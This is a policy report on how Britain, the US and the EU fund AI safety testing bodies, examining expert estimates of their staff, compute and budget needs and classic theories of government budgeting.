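# How governments respond to expert requests for AI safety staff, compute and funding

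## AI safety bodies and how they get public money

An AI safety body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities or supervises the companies that develop them. Governments began to found such bodies in late 2023, and experts have since given governments resource estimates, which are figures for how many staff, how much computing power ("compute") and how much money the work needs. Finance ministries and legislatures decide whether to act on these estimates, using procedures far older than the technology. Three bodies come up often in the debate: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office.

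### The three bodies

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that the pace of their own field surprised them. Sunak recalled the meeting for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He announced the institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable at the time, often before release.

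AISI cannot compel companies to do anything. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* includes a House of Lords exchange in which a peer complained that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models before their launch and that Anthropic launched them anyway. The minister confirmed that the tests took place. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. That July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had called for a regulator with the power to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). At the end of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help, according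 to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

CAISI also dates from November 2023, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name and shifted the centre's focus towards competitiveness and foreign threats, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes. In September 2026 a presidential order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reported. The centre's NIST web page now uses a third name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards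 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This report uses CAISI for both later names.

CAISI is the industry's main contact in the US government for testing. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements under which CAISI examines models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Participation is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for developers to give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* compares that order with a bill of 10 November that would make reviews compulsory but assign them to the National Security Agency instead of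 CAISI. Under the bill the reviewers have 30 days, with a possible 30 more. If they miss the deadline the developer may deploy anyway, so an understaffed agency would let models through without a completed review.

The European Commission created the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, by a decision of January 2024. The Office has sole authority to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes this division. Unlike AISI and CAISI, the Office can compel AI providers to comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers that take effect under the Act on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91) and evaluate a model, or have independent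 experts do so, with access to its source code (Article 92). It can also order a provider to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market (Article 93). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For refusing information or access, it is 1 per cent or €7.5 million.

A staff shortage affects these bodies differently because their powers differ. AISI and CAISI test what companies agree to show them, so they can respond to a shortage by taking on fewer models. The AI Office has to oversee every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, however many staff it has.

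### What staff, compute and money buy

To test whether a model can break into a computer network, an AI safety body's staff first build a mock network, decide what counts as success and write the software that runs the model on the task. The model then attempts the task many times, because its behaviour varies between attempts, and every attempt uses compute. A task on which the model works alone for hours uses far more compute than a short question and answer. Afterwards the staff read the logs. A failed attempt may mean that the model lacked the skill, that it refused, or that the test was faulty, and only someone who understands the test can tell which.

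How much compute the body must supply depends on how it accesses the model. If the developer runs the model, the body sends questions and either pays for usage or receives free credits. If the body runs the model itself, as it can when the model's files are public, it must own or rent specialised chips.

Public money pays for staff and compute, and for outsiders such as contractors who build tests or biologists who judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. But hiring does not rise in proportion to funding. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, according to Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, but Christoph says few independent evaluators are able to assess frontier models, and every AI safety body recruits from this group. CAISI seeks guest researchers and joint work with non-profits in addition to ordinary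 federal hiring, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. A body's absorptive capacity is its ability to turn new money into working staff and equipment. A finance ministry that doubts this capacity has a legitimate reason to provide less than the experts requested.

### How a request travels

In the United States, NIST draws up its budget and sends it to the Department of Commerce, which adjusts it and passes it to the Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office. The result goes to Congress as part of the President's request. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes both executive steps as meant to align the budget with the administration's priorities. This worked in CAISI's favour in the request for fiscal year 2027. The President asked to increase the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory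 programmes as a whole.

Congress then sets its own figures. The budget committees set an overall ceiling, which the appropriations committees divide among their subcommittees. CAISI's money comes under the subcommittee for commerce, justice and science, so the centre competes with the FBI, the census and NASA for a share of a total that was $82.6 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The House and the Senate write separate versions of the spending bill, reconcile them and send the result to the President to sign. The resulting law, called an appropriation, provides the money. An authorisation is a separate law that permits a programme to receive up to a certain sum but does not provide the money.

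The fiscal year begins on 1 October. If the appropriation is late, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at roughly last year's rate and generally bars them from starting anything new. Delays are normal. The President signed the act for fiscal year 2026 on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the year. A mature agency can manage on last year's rate, but a small body that expects its budget to more than double has to operate at about half the expected rate or less until the appropriation passes.

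In June 2026, when Gates and Szakal presented their timeline, NIST was dealing with three fiscal years at once. It was spending its 2026 money, waiting for Congress to act on the 2027 request, and preparing the 2028 request. An expert estimate published that month came too late for the President's 2027 request. Unless a congressional committee added money itself, the estimate could first affect the fiscal 2028 budget, which starts in October 2027.

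In Britain, funding for an AI safety body depends mainly on the Treasury. A body inside a department, such as AISI, writes a business case that explains why the spending is needed, compares the options by cost and benefit, and shows that the department can afford the plan and carry it out. The department then chooses what to include in its bid for the spending review, in which the Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years. The 2025 review set day-to-day spending up to spring 2029. Parliament votes on the money every year, but the House of Commons can only reduce the government's estimates, so members who think AISI is too small can complain but cannot vote it more money. Most of the bargaining happens in private, so a failed bid may leave no public record.

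The Treasury can also add money between reviews, as it did for AI security in the October 2026 Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced this in advance. The department that bids for money may also close. AISI developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which closed in 2026. The references in an August letter from the Royal Statistical Society to the AI minister reflect the closure, but AISI's website still named the old department as its parent on 30 November.

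The EU plans its spending furthest ahead. Its seven-year budget, the multiannual financial framework, caps each broad category of spending, and the present one ends in 2027. When the Commission proposes a law with costs, it attaches a financial statement that estimates the money and staff required and shows whether the staff will fill new posts or move from other work. Parliament and the member states then amend the proposal and may add tasks, as they did with the AI Act. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models, so its financial statement could not have costed the job the AI Office now has.

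Each yearly EU budget contains a table of posts, which limits how many permanent and temporary officials the Commission as a whole may employ at each grade. The Commission's management decides how many of those posts go to the AI Office, and it can also hire contract staff outside the table if it finds the money. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, which falls within the next seven-year budget framework, beginning in 2028.

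### Who does the asking

Some of the experts advise governments officially. President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. Such advisers have access to the government and may moderate their figures to keep it. Think tanks are freer, but many promote a cause. ControlAI, a British advocacy group, wants AISI to become a regulator, and a high estimate of what a regulator needs would help its campaign.

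Parliamentary witnesses and learned societies tend to report shortages of expertise in their own fields. The Royal Statistical Society told the AI minister that regulation had developed faster than the capability to evaluate AI systems, and that the remedy was more statistical expertise. It may well be right, though as a society of statisticians it has an interest in that remedy.

A body's own staff know its workload best, and they also gain most directly if it grows. The directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to the prime minister in late November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and The Straits Times reported the warning that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Sometimes the adviser is also the applicant.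 Jade Leung is both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and the Cabinet Office announced both roles together in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

AI companies also ask governments to fund safety bodies; ABC News reported that OpenAI has urged US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company may sincerely want a competent public tester, and it may also prefer a well-funded voluntary one to a regulator that can fine it. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in model credits to a British biosecurity initiative, compared with £165 million of public money, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. People also move from government to industry. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee voiced concern that Matt Clifford,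 formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, had taken a global lobbying role.

Nearly all of these interests push the estimate up, and treasury officials, who hear similar pleas from every other field, discount it accordingly. The estimate may still be right, even if the people who made it have an interest in a higher figure.

### Four responses

A request is *met* if the government grants it in full and *trimmed* if the government grants only part of it. For fiscal year 2027, the House bill met the administration's request for $87.8 million for NIST's buildings and trimmed its request for NIST's laboratory programmes from $729.2 million to $725.4 million. These are the decisions of one chamber, and the final law may differ.

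A request is *postponed* if the decision moves to a later date or another forum. An authorisation often has this effect. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it. Even if the bill passes, appropriators still have to provide the money. A request is *unanswered* if nobody gives a decision, as commonly happens with think-tank figures. Pour Demain's figure of 160 staff appears to be an example. No procedure obliges the Commission to reply, and Christoph mentions no reply.

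Governments often publish the amount they grant but not the amount requested, and without both figures it is impossible to tell how fully they met a request. Britain announced an extra £120 million for AISI in October 2026, but The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives no figure for what the institute had sought. The sum could be everything it asked for or only half.

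### From acceptance to staff in post

Meeting an expert request takes four stages: the government says it agrees, provides the money and lets the body spend it, and then the body fills the posts. An accepted request can still produce nothing if a later stage fails. A body's shortfall is the gap between what experts estimated it needs and what it has on a given date, and it can arise at any stage.

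In October 2026, Narayan argued that laws achieve little unless the state builds expert institutions to enforce them, citing the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This is a clear endorsement of the principle, but it does not provide any funding. Governments can also support new legal powers without enacting them. ControlAI says the government promised to make AISI a statutory body in its January 2025 response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Twenty-one months later, Narayan committed to legislate "wherever necessary".

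The President backed an increase in CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2027, but in November 2026, a month into that year, ABC News still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year. A signed appropriation does not release the money at once. The timeline that Gates and Szakal presented includes a further step for fiscal year 2026, in which the executive branch reviews NIST's spending plan. Each month that such a review takes leaves one month less to hire or sign contracts.

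A safety body also needs someone to take the director's job and stay in it. CAISI got a new director in April 2026, but the administration fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was running the centre as acting director, in addition to his own job.

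## How experts estimate what an AI safety body needs

Experts mostly estimate what an AI safety body needs in one of two ways. For a bottom-up estimate, they list the body's tasks, decide how many people and how much equipment each task takes, and add up the cost. For a benchmark estimate, they look up what a comparable body has and ask for the same, perhaps adjusted for the size of the country. A benchmark is quicker to make and easy to explain to a minister, but a bottom-up estimate lets a sceptical official change one assumption and see how the total changes.

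### The Institute for Progress model

In 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington innovation policy think tank, published a bottom-up estimate of what CAISI needs. It drew the centre's tasks from the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, and from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement of the centre's present mandate, then sorted them into four workstreams.

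Developing evaluations and standards is the largest expense, at $24.6 million a year. The staff would build tests of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, whether a foreign model contains a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour), and how well a model withstands deliberate attack. They would also write standards for matters that no test can settle, such as the design of a secure government data centre.

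Running the tests and monitoring the field would cost another $13.7 million. The institute wants CAISI to regularly assess all models, open and proprietary, American and foreign. For each model, staff would try different software set-ups to find its best performance, then read hundreds of pages of logs. A further $10.2 million would pay for distributing the findings, representing the United States in international standards bodies and dealing with industry. The remaining $3.5 million would pay for bringing frontier expertise into government through recruitment, hackathons and joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

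The institute bases its estimate of the cost of a post on a salary of $195,200, the 2025 Washington rate for the top step of GS-15, the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale. It multiplies this by 1.8 because NIST's internal running costs, including salaries, are 1.78 times its salary bill. This gives about $350,000 per post. The institute uses the same figure for everyone, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

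It then adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, a ratio in line with those at AISI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Other overheads add 10 per cent to the pay bill. Contracts and grants add 10 per cent of the resulting sum, and compute adds 8 per cent of that same sum.

The institute estimated the cost of two versions of the centre. A "limited" CAISI, at $26 million a year, would write baseline standards and run its core tests on new American and foreign models. It would have little capacity to work with industry or guide what the intelligence agencies collect on foreign AI projects. The President's request for fiscal year 2027, $27 million by the institute's count, would roughly pay for this version. An "equipped" CAISI, at $84 million, would carry out every task on the list.

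### From $52 million to $84 million

The four workstreams add up to $52 million, which pays for about 149 posts at $350,000 each. The table below applies the institute's additions to that sum, first with the lowest support staffing it allows and then with the highest. The last column shows the support staffing needed to reach the $84 million total.

| $ million a year | One support post per 10 | One support post per 6 | Needed to reach $84 million |
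|---|---|---|---|
| Four workstreams | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Support staff | 5.2 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Other overheads (10%) | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants (10%) | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Compute (8%) | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Total (rounded) | 74.2 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

The published rules therefore give a total $5 million to $10 million below the published one. To reach $84 million, CAISI would need one support post for every four technical posts, which is well outside the stated range. The most likely explanation is that the total includes leadership and briefing staff, whom the institute mentions alongside support staff but does not price separately in its text. The institute also describes the total as "up to" $84 million. It has published a spreadsheet with each cost, which is a better source than the ratios for the number of support posts in any budget submission that uses the $84 million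 figure.

However, the estimate may count some overhead costs twice, which would make it too high. The multiplier of 1.8 already covers NIST's internal running costs, and the institute then adds 10 per cent for "other overhead costs". If the multiplier covers these too, the total drops by $7.6 million, to about $76 million.

Neither discrepancy is large enough to discredit the estimate. Both are much smaller than the $58 million between the institute's own two scenarios.

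### Which assumption moves the total most

The whole model reduces to one line of arithmetic:

total = posts × cost per post × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + compute share)

The total is $84 million for about 185 posts of all kinds, at $350,000 per post and with a compute share of 8%. Each post adds about $454,000, including its share of overheads, contracts and compute. By the same arithmetic, the limited centre has about 57 posts.

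| Change to the equipped centre | New total ($ million) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per post rises from $350,000 to $450,000 | 108 | +24 |
| Cost per post falls to $250,000 | 60 | −24 |
| Compute share doubles to 16% | 90 | +6 |
| CAISI drops work on findings, international standards and industry | 68 | −16 |
| CAISI drops the development of evaluations and standards | 44 | −40 |
| CAISI does only the institute's "limited" list | 26 | −58 |

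(The rows that drop a workstream assume that support staff shrink in proportion.)

The estimate depends most on the list of tasks, which determines the number of posts. A 10 per cent change in the number of posts has the same effect as a 10 per cent change in the cost of each post, but the number can vary far more, by a factor of three across the institute's own scenarios. Pay has the next largest effect, and the estimate for it is probably too low for the people who are hardest to hire. The institute says CAISI will have to pay senior researchers and team leads more than the GS-15 maximum to compete with industry.

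Experts also have to decide which tasks to include in an estimate. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that nearly two fifths of the Action Plan's recommendations involve the Department of Commerce, and proposes a new laboratory at the department to help with them. If that laboratory took over research into how models work and how to make them robust, CAISI would need less money, but the government might not spend less overall.

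Compute has the smallest effect in the table, but mainly because the institute ties it to the pay bill. The compute a centre uses depends on how many models it tests, how many tasks each model attempts, how many attempts it makes at each task and what each attempt costs. Suppose that CAISI tested 30 models a year on 500 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Those 150,000 attempts would cost $3 million at $20 each, well within the $5.7 million the institute allows. If longer tasks raised the price to $200 an attempt, the bill would be $30 million, while the number of staff would hardly change. If developers provided free access, the bill would fall to almost nothing. A fixed 8 per cent reflects none of this, so compute is the part of the estimate most likely to be badly wrong in either direction.

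The institute also assumes that evaluations, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, so CAISI can hire most of its engineers early and move them to other work later. This seems optimistic. A test no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a safe one once every new model passes it, and the institute's own case for more money begins with two model releases that brought a "significant jump" in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. If CAISI has to rebuild its tests every year or two, the engineers in its most expensive workstream will never be free for other work.

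### Borrowing a figure from another body

The institute also used AISI as a benchmark. While preparing the estimate, it spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared the proposed staffing with that of peer bodies. It describes the $84 million as "on par" with them. This is true of AISI, whose parent department at the time planned to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). At $1.35 to the pound, that is $89 million and then $81 million a year, so the $84 million for an equipped CAISI falls between the two.

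The agreement between the two methods is not independent confirmation, because the authors knew AISI's staffing when they chose CAISI's. AISI's budget also doesn't show how much testing a country needs. DSIT describes the £60 million as funding for "planned activity to maintain current operations", so it reflects what the British government had decided to keep funding. A year after publishing the plan, the government announced another £120 million.

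A comparison of two budgets depends on choices that are rarely stated with the result. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in 2026 that AISI had "almost six times" CAISI's funding. It put CAISI's funding at about $15 million by adding that year's $10 million appropriation to half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Without the loan, CAISI's base is $10 million, while the President's request for 2027 uses a base of $11 million.

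| AISI's budget | CAISI at $15 million | CAISI at $11 million | CAISI at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| £66 million ($89 million), 2025/26 | 5.9 times | 8.1 times | 8.9 times |
| £60 million ($81 million), 2026/27 | 5.4 times | 7.4 times | 8.1 times |

AISI's budget can correctly be described as "almost six times" or "eight times" CAISI's, depending on the budget year and the CAISI base used. AISI's 2025/26 budget is about six times the $15 million base, which includes the loan, and nine times the $10 million base, which excludes it. The multiple is eight if that budget is compared with the $11 million base, or if the 2026/27 budget is compared with the $10 million base. The $15 million base better describes what CAISI could spend in fiscal year 2026, but the loan runs out, so the $10 million base better describes what Congress provides. The Institute for Progress also points out that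 the loan predates the centre's present mandate and had a narrower purpose.

A benchmark based on staff gives yet another estimate. Transformer puts AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's and its funding at six times. If both figures are right, AISI spends nearly twice as much per person, perhaps because it buys more compute or gives more grants. An adviser who wants CAISI to match AISI could therefore ask for three times the staff or six times the money.

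The Institute for Progress says the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain does. The text doesn't show the calculation, but the figure would be right only if the US government spent about ten times as much in total as the British government. In round figures, the federal government spends $7 trillion a year and the British state spends £1.3 trillion, or nearly $1.8 trillion, so the ratio is about four. That gives $320 million to $360 million, less than half the institute's figure. A narrower British total, such as departmental budgets without pensions and debt interest, would bring the result closer to $850 million, but a fair comparison would exclude the same items from the American total.

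Even the corrected figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs. Testing a model takes the same work in the United States as in Britain, and both countries face much the same list of frontier models. A government with a bigger budget can more easily afford the tests, but it does not need proportionally more of them. The institute's other comparisons, with the price of one F-35 fighter or just under an hour of US military spending, also concern what the country can afford. They may well persuade a legislator, but they are not evidence that $84 million is the right amount.

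### The figure of 160 for the AI Office

Because the AI Office cannot choose which providers to oversee, an estimate of its needs should start from how much work those providers create.

The best-known estimate, from the think tank Pour Demain, is that the Office needs at least 160 staff by 2030. Christoph, who reports the estimate, adds that the Office's projected staff and budget seemed inadequate to Pour Demain, but he does not explain how it arrived at 160. On his account alone, the number could be based on a list of tasks, the size of another regulator or the judgement of people who know the Office. A list of tasks would be easier to defend in a budget negotiation than a comparison or an expert's judgement, because an official could check it line by line.

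Pour Demain's figure of 160 staff is for supervising general-purpose models, so it is better compared with the AI Office's safety unit than with the whole Office, most of which does other work. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. This suggests a shortfall of about 120 people, rather than the 20 or so implied by a comparison with the whole Office.

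*EU blir världens AI-polis*, an August 2026 article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, quotes a researcher who gives similar numbers, with about 35 people supervising the most powerful models and probably more than 150 needed. The article does not say how the researcher reached the higher figure, which may be an independent estimate or a repeat of Pour Demain's. It should not count as a second piece of evidence until someone explains how it was calculated.

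Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called in the European Business Review for the Office to have more than 200 staff. His figure is purely a benchmark, matched to the 200 promised to the team that enforces the Digital Services Act. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the Office itself plans to add 53 people. That figure is closer to a bottom-up estimate because the posts are tied to particular new tasks. The tasks come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to a Council of the EU document, the Office takes over supervision of many AI systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms, and from 2028 it runs a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out products. Since the 53 posts come with extra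 work, they would not by themselves close the gap that Pour Demain identified.

A caseload model is a more rigorous way to estimate what a supervisor needs. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) simulates a supervisory body that receives reports about AI models month by month. During an initial observation period, the body records how many reports arrive and how complex they are. The researchers then set its monthly capacity to the average resources needed to handle a month's reports, multiplied by a factor called C₀. If C₀ is 1, the body can keep up on average. They deliberately set it below 1, which guarantees a backlog, so it matters which reports the body handles first. They compare this to data protection authorities in Europe, which often have too few resources for the complaints they receive.

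A small shortage adds up quickly. If C₀ is 0.8 and intake stays steady, a fifth of each month's work is left undone, and after ten months the backlog equals two months of intake.

The researchers used this set-up to compare ways of prioritising reports, but the calculation can also be reversed to estimate staffing. If an office receives 200 reports a month and each takes two days, it needs 400 working days a month, or about 22 people at 18 working days each, before counting managers, lawyers or anyone to test the models. This is harder to estimate for the AI Office because its power to compel providers took effect only in August 2026. Anyone who estimated its needs before then had to guess how much work that power would create, but real figures will be available in a year or two.

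### Objections to the estimates

The people who make these estimates usually want the body to succeed. The Institute for Progress (2025) advised the government on what the AI Action Plan should contain, in a submission dated 15 March, and the following year it estimated the cost of the plan's tasks for CAISI. Pour Demain also has a connection to the rules that its proposed 160 staff would enforce. Farrell, who co-leads its work on EU AI policy, co-wrote *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (Farrell and Emborg, 2024), which explains the code that the AI Office developed with outside groups.

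The Institute for Progress makes its assumptions fairly easy to examine, because it states its pay rate and multiplier and admits where they mislead. Some of its choices lower the total. It assigns few posts to testing general capability, because industry already does this well, and it assumes that other agencies will help build the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Other think tanks share its general view. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), for example, also asks Congress for more funding. But widespread agreement that CAISI needs more money is not evidence that $84 million is a more accurate estimate than $50 million.

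A finance ministry might also object that it has no obligation to fund the tasks. The Action Plan's recommendations do not bind agencies, as the Institute for Progress concedes in a footnote. The government could respond to the estimate by cutting tasks from the list, and the model can be used to calculate how much that would save. Supporters can reply that governments routinely pay for work that no statute requires, and that an administration that publishes a plan should know what it would cost.

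A legal duty to fund an AI safety body gives it only limited help in budget negotiations. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act says that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but the same sentence begins "Without prejudice to the budgetary procedure" and sets no minimum. The Office's supporters can quote the law, but they still need an estimate to show what "adequate" means.

The most serious weakness of such estimates is that nobody yet knows how accurate they are. The Institute for Progress does not test its method on a body whose budget and output are already known. AISI allows a rough test, since its minister says it has more than a hundred technical experts. With one support post for every six experts, the Institute for Progress's formula gives a budget of at least $53 million, compared with the $81 million to $89 million that DSIT planned. The two figures would match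 if AISI had 150 to 170 technical staff, which is consistent with "more than a hundred". If it has closer to a hundred, the formula leaves out much of what such a body spends.

Checking output is even harder. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found that model evaluation had advanced further than the plan's proposal for a financial market in compute. CAISI contributed to that progress on about $15 million a year. This could mean that the tasks cost less than the institute thinks, or that CAISI has done only the easier ones. To tell which, someone would have to record how many models CAISI tested, how thoroughly and at what cost, and compare the results with the estimate. The argument for using the model behind the estimate in the meantime is that a finance ministry has to choose some figure, and last year's budget was never checked against results either.

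A cost model can price a given list of tasks and show which items account for most of the total. It cannot show whether the tasks are worth doing, whether CAISI could find 185 suitable people, or whether anyone would act on their findings. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. While that lasts, much of the $10.2 million for distributing findings and working with industry would buy very little, however carefully the institute costed it. The model also covers only two scenarios, $26 million and $84 million, so it doesn't show an appropriator choosing between $40 million and $50 million what the extra $10 million would buy.

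## What budget theory and statistics predict for such requests

A budget official who receives an estimate of $84 million usually compares it with what the body got last year. Political scientists have studied this habit since the 1960s. Their theories give some idea of how a finance ministry or legislature will treat a request, whether or not its arithmetic is sound.

### Advocates, guardians and the base

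In his classic *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that no economic theory can determine how much a government should spend on one activity instead of another, because the answer depends on whose preferences count. Governments settle the question politically, through votes, vetoes and bargaining.

In Wildavsky's account, agencies predictably act as advocates, who ask for more, while budget offices and appropriations committees act as guardians, who look for something to cut. Both start from the base, by which he meant the shared expectation that a programme would carry on at about its present level, and not just last year's figure. Only the proposed increase therefore needs a defence. Nobody can re-examine the whole of government every year, but a committee that looks only at increases can finish before the fiscal year ends.

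Agencies and committees also anticipate each other. An agency that expects a cut asks for more than it needs, and a committee that expects padding cuts the request without knowing where the padding is. But an agency that pads too obviously loses the committee's trust, and one that asks for no increase appears to have nothing important to do. Richard Fenno's study of congressional appropriations, *The Power of the Purse* (1966), found that the House committee cut roughly three quarters of the bureau requests he examined, yet most of those bureaus' budgets still grew.

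If officials routinely cut every request by 10 per cent, an outside expert's unpadded estimate of $84 million becomes $75.6 million, and the body has to drop tasks it needs to do. An expert who expects the cut may add 10 per cent in advance, which gives officials a reason to keep cutting. The size of the increase is also a problem. Wildavsky regarded proposals far from the base as a poor use of an official's time and political credit, since they reopen disputes that the base had settled.

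*The Theory of the Budgetary Process* (Malachowski, Bookheimer and Lowery, 1987) reviewed the theory for fiscal years 1948 to 1984 and noted evidence that the roles Fenno and Wildavsky described had changed considerably, and that party mattered more than the theory allowed. *Aaron Wildavsky*, a later chapter on the book, describes how economic and fiscal crises challenged the idea that budgets change only in small steps. CAISI's case also differs from the usual roles, because the President's budget office, normally a guardian, approved a request for more than twice the centre's base.

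### Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau

Wildavsky's advocates ask for more because that is their job. William Niskanen, an American economist and former defence analyst, offered a less charitable explanation in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He argued that the head of a bureau seeks the largest budget the funder will accept, because a larger budget brings the head more pay, staff, reputation and influence. The bureau also knows what its work costs, while the funder knows only roughly what the work is worth. As the sole supplier, the bureau can offer a whole programme at a single price, which the funder must either accept or reject.

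Suppose, with invented figures, that a legislature values the first model evaluation of the year at $2 million and each further one at $20,000 less than the one before. Each evaluation costs $1.2 million. The legislature would do best to buy about 40, since any more would cost more than they are worth. It would spend $48 million on work worth about $64 million. But the bureau can propose 80 evaluations for $96 million, and the legislature will accept because it values all 80 at slightly more than that. The last evaluation costs $1.2 million and is worth about $400,000. The bureau has doubled its output and its budget, and the legislature has gained almost nothing overall.

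The doubling happens whenever the value of each extra unit of work falls in a straight line and its cost is constant or rises in a straight line, provided the last unit is still worth something to the funder. It also depends heavily on the offer being all or nothing. Gary Miller and Terry Moe pointed out in 1983 that legislators can hide how much they value the work, demand prices for different amounts of it, or investigate costs themselves. In the example, a legislature that could see the cost of each evaluation would fund only 40.

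Critics also doubted that officials seek the largest possible budget. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued that managers care more about money they can spend freely than about their total budget, and Niskanen later accepted much of this. In Britain, Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials would often rather run a small, prestigious office close to ministers than a large one with many junior staff. The evidence that officials gain personally is also weak, as Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found only a slight connection between the growth of US federal agencies and their employees' pay.

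Niskanen's argument fits AI safety bodies only in part. Their funders lack technical knowledge, and few officials could say whether an evaluation should cost $20,000 or $2 million. But funders can get cost information elsewhere. A treasury can compare AISI with CAISI, or ask METR what it pays for similar work. An outside estimate with a published spreadsheet, like the one from the Institute for Progress, also reduces the bodies' information advantage, though it makes their requests easier to trim.

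Niskanen's theory predicts that the director of a body competing with AI companies for researchers would choose another fifty posts over freedom to set salaries. In Dunleavy's version, the director may care more about that freedom and might accept a smaller staff in exchange.

### A budget rule with two numbers

In 1966 Otto Davis, M. A. H. Dempster and Wildavsky turned the account of advocates and guardians into equations, in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*. In the simplest version, an agency requests a fixed multiple, b, of last year's appropriation, and Congress appropriates a fixed share, a, of what the agency requests. With x for the request, y for the appropriation and t for the year:

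x(t) = b × y(t−1)

y(t) = a × x(t)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives y(t) = a × b × y(t−1). The budget grows if a × b is more than 1 and shrinks if it is less. The full model adds a random term to each equation for that year's special circumstances. In other versions, the agency also considers how far Congress departed from the agency's last request, or Congress considers its own recent departures from its usual practice.

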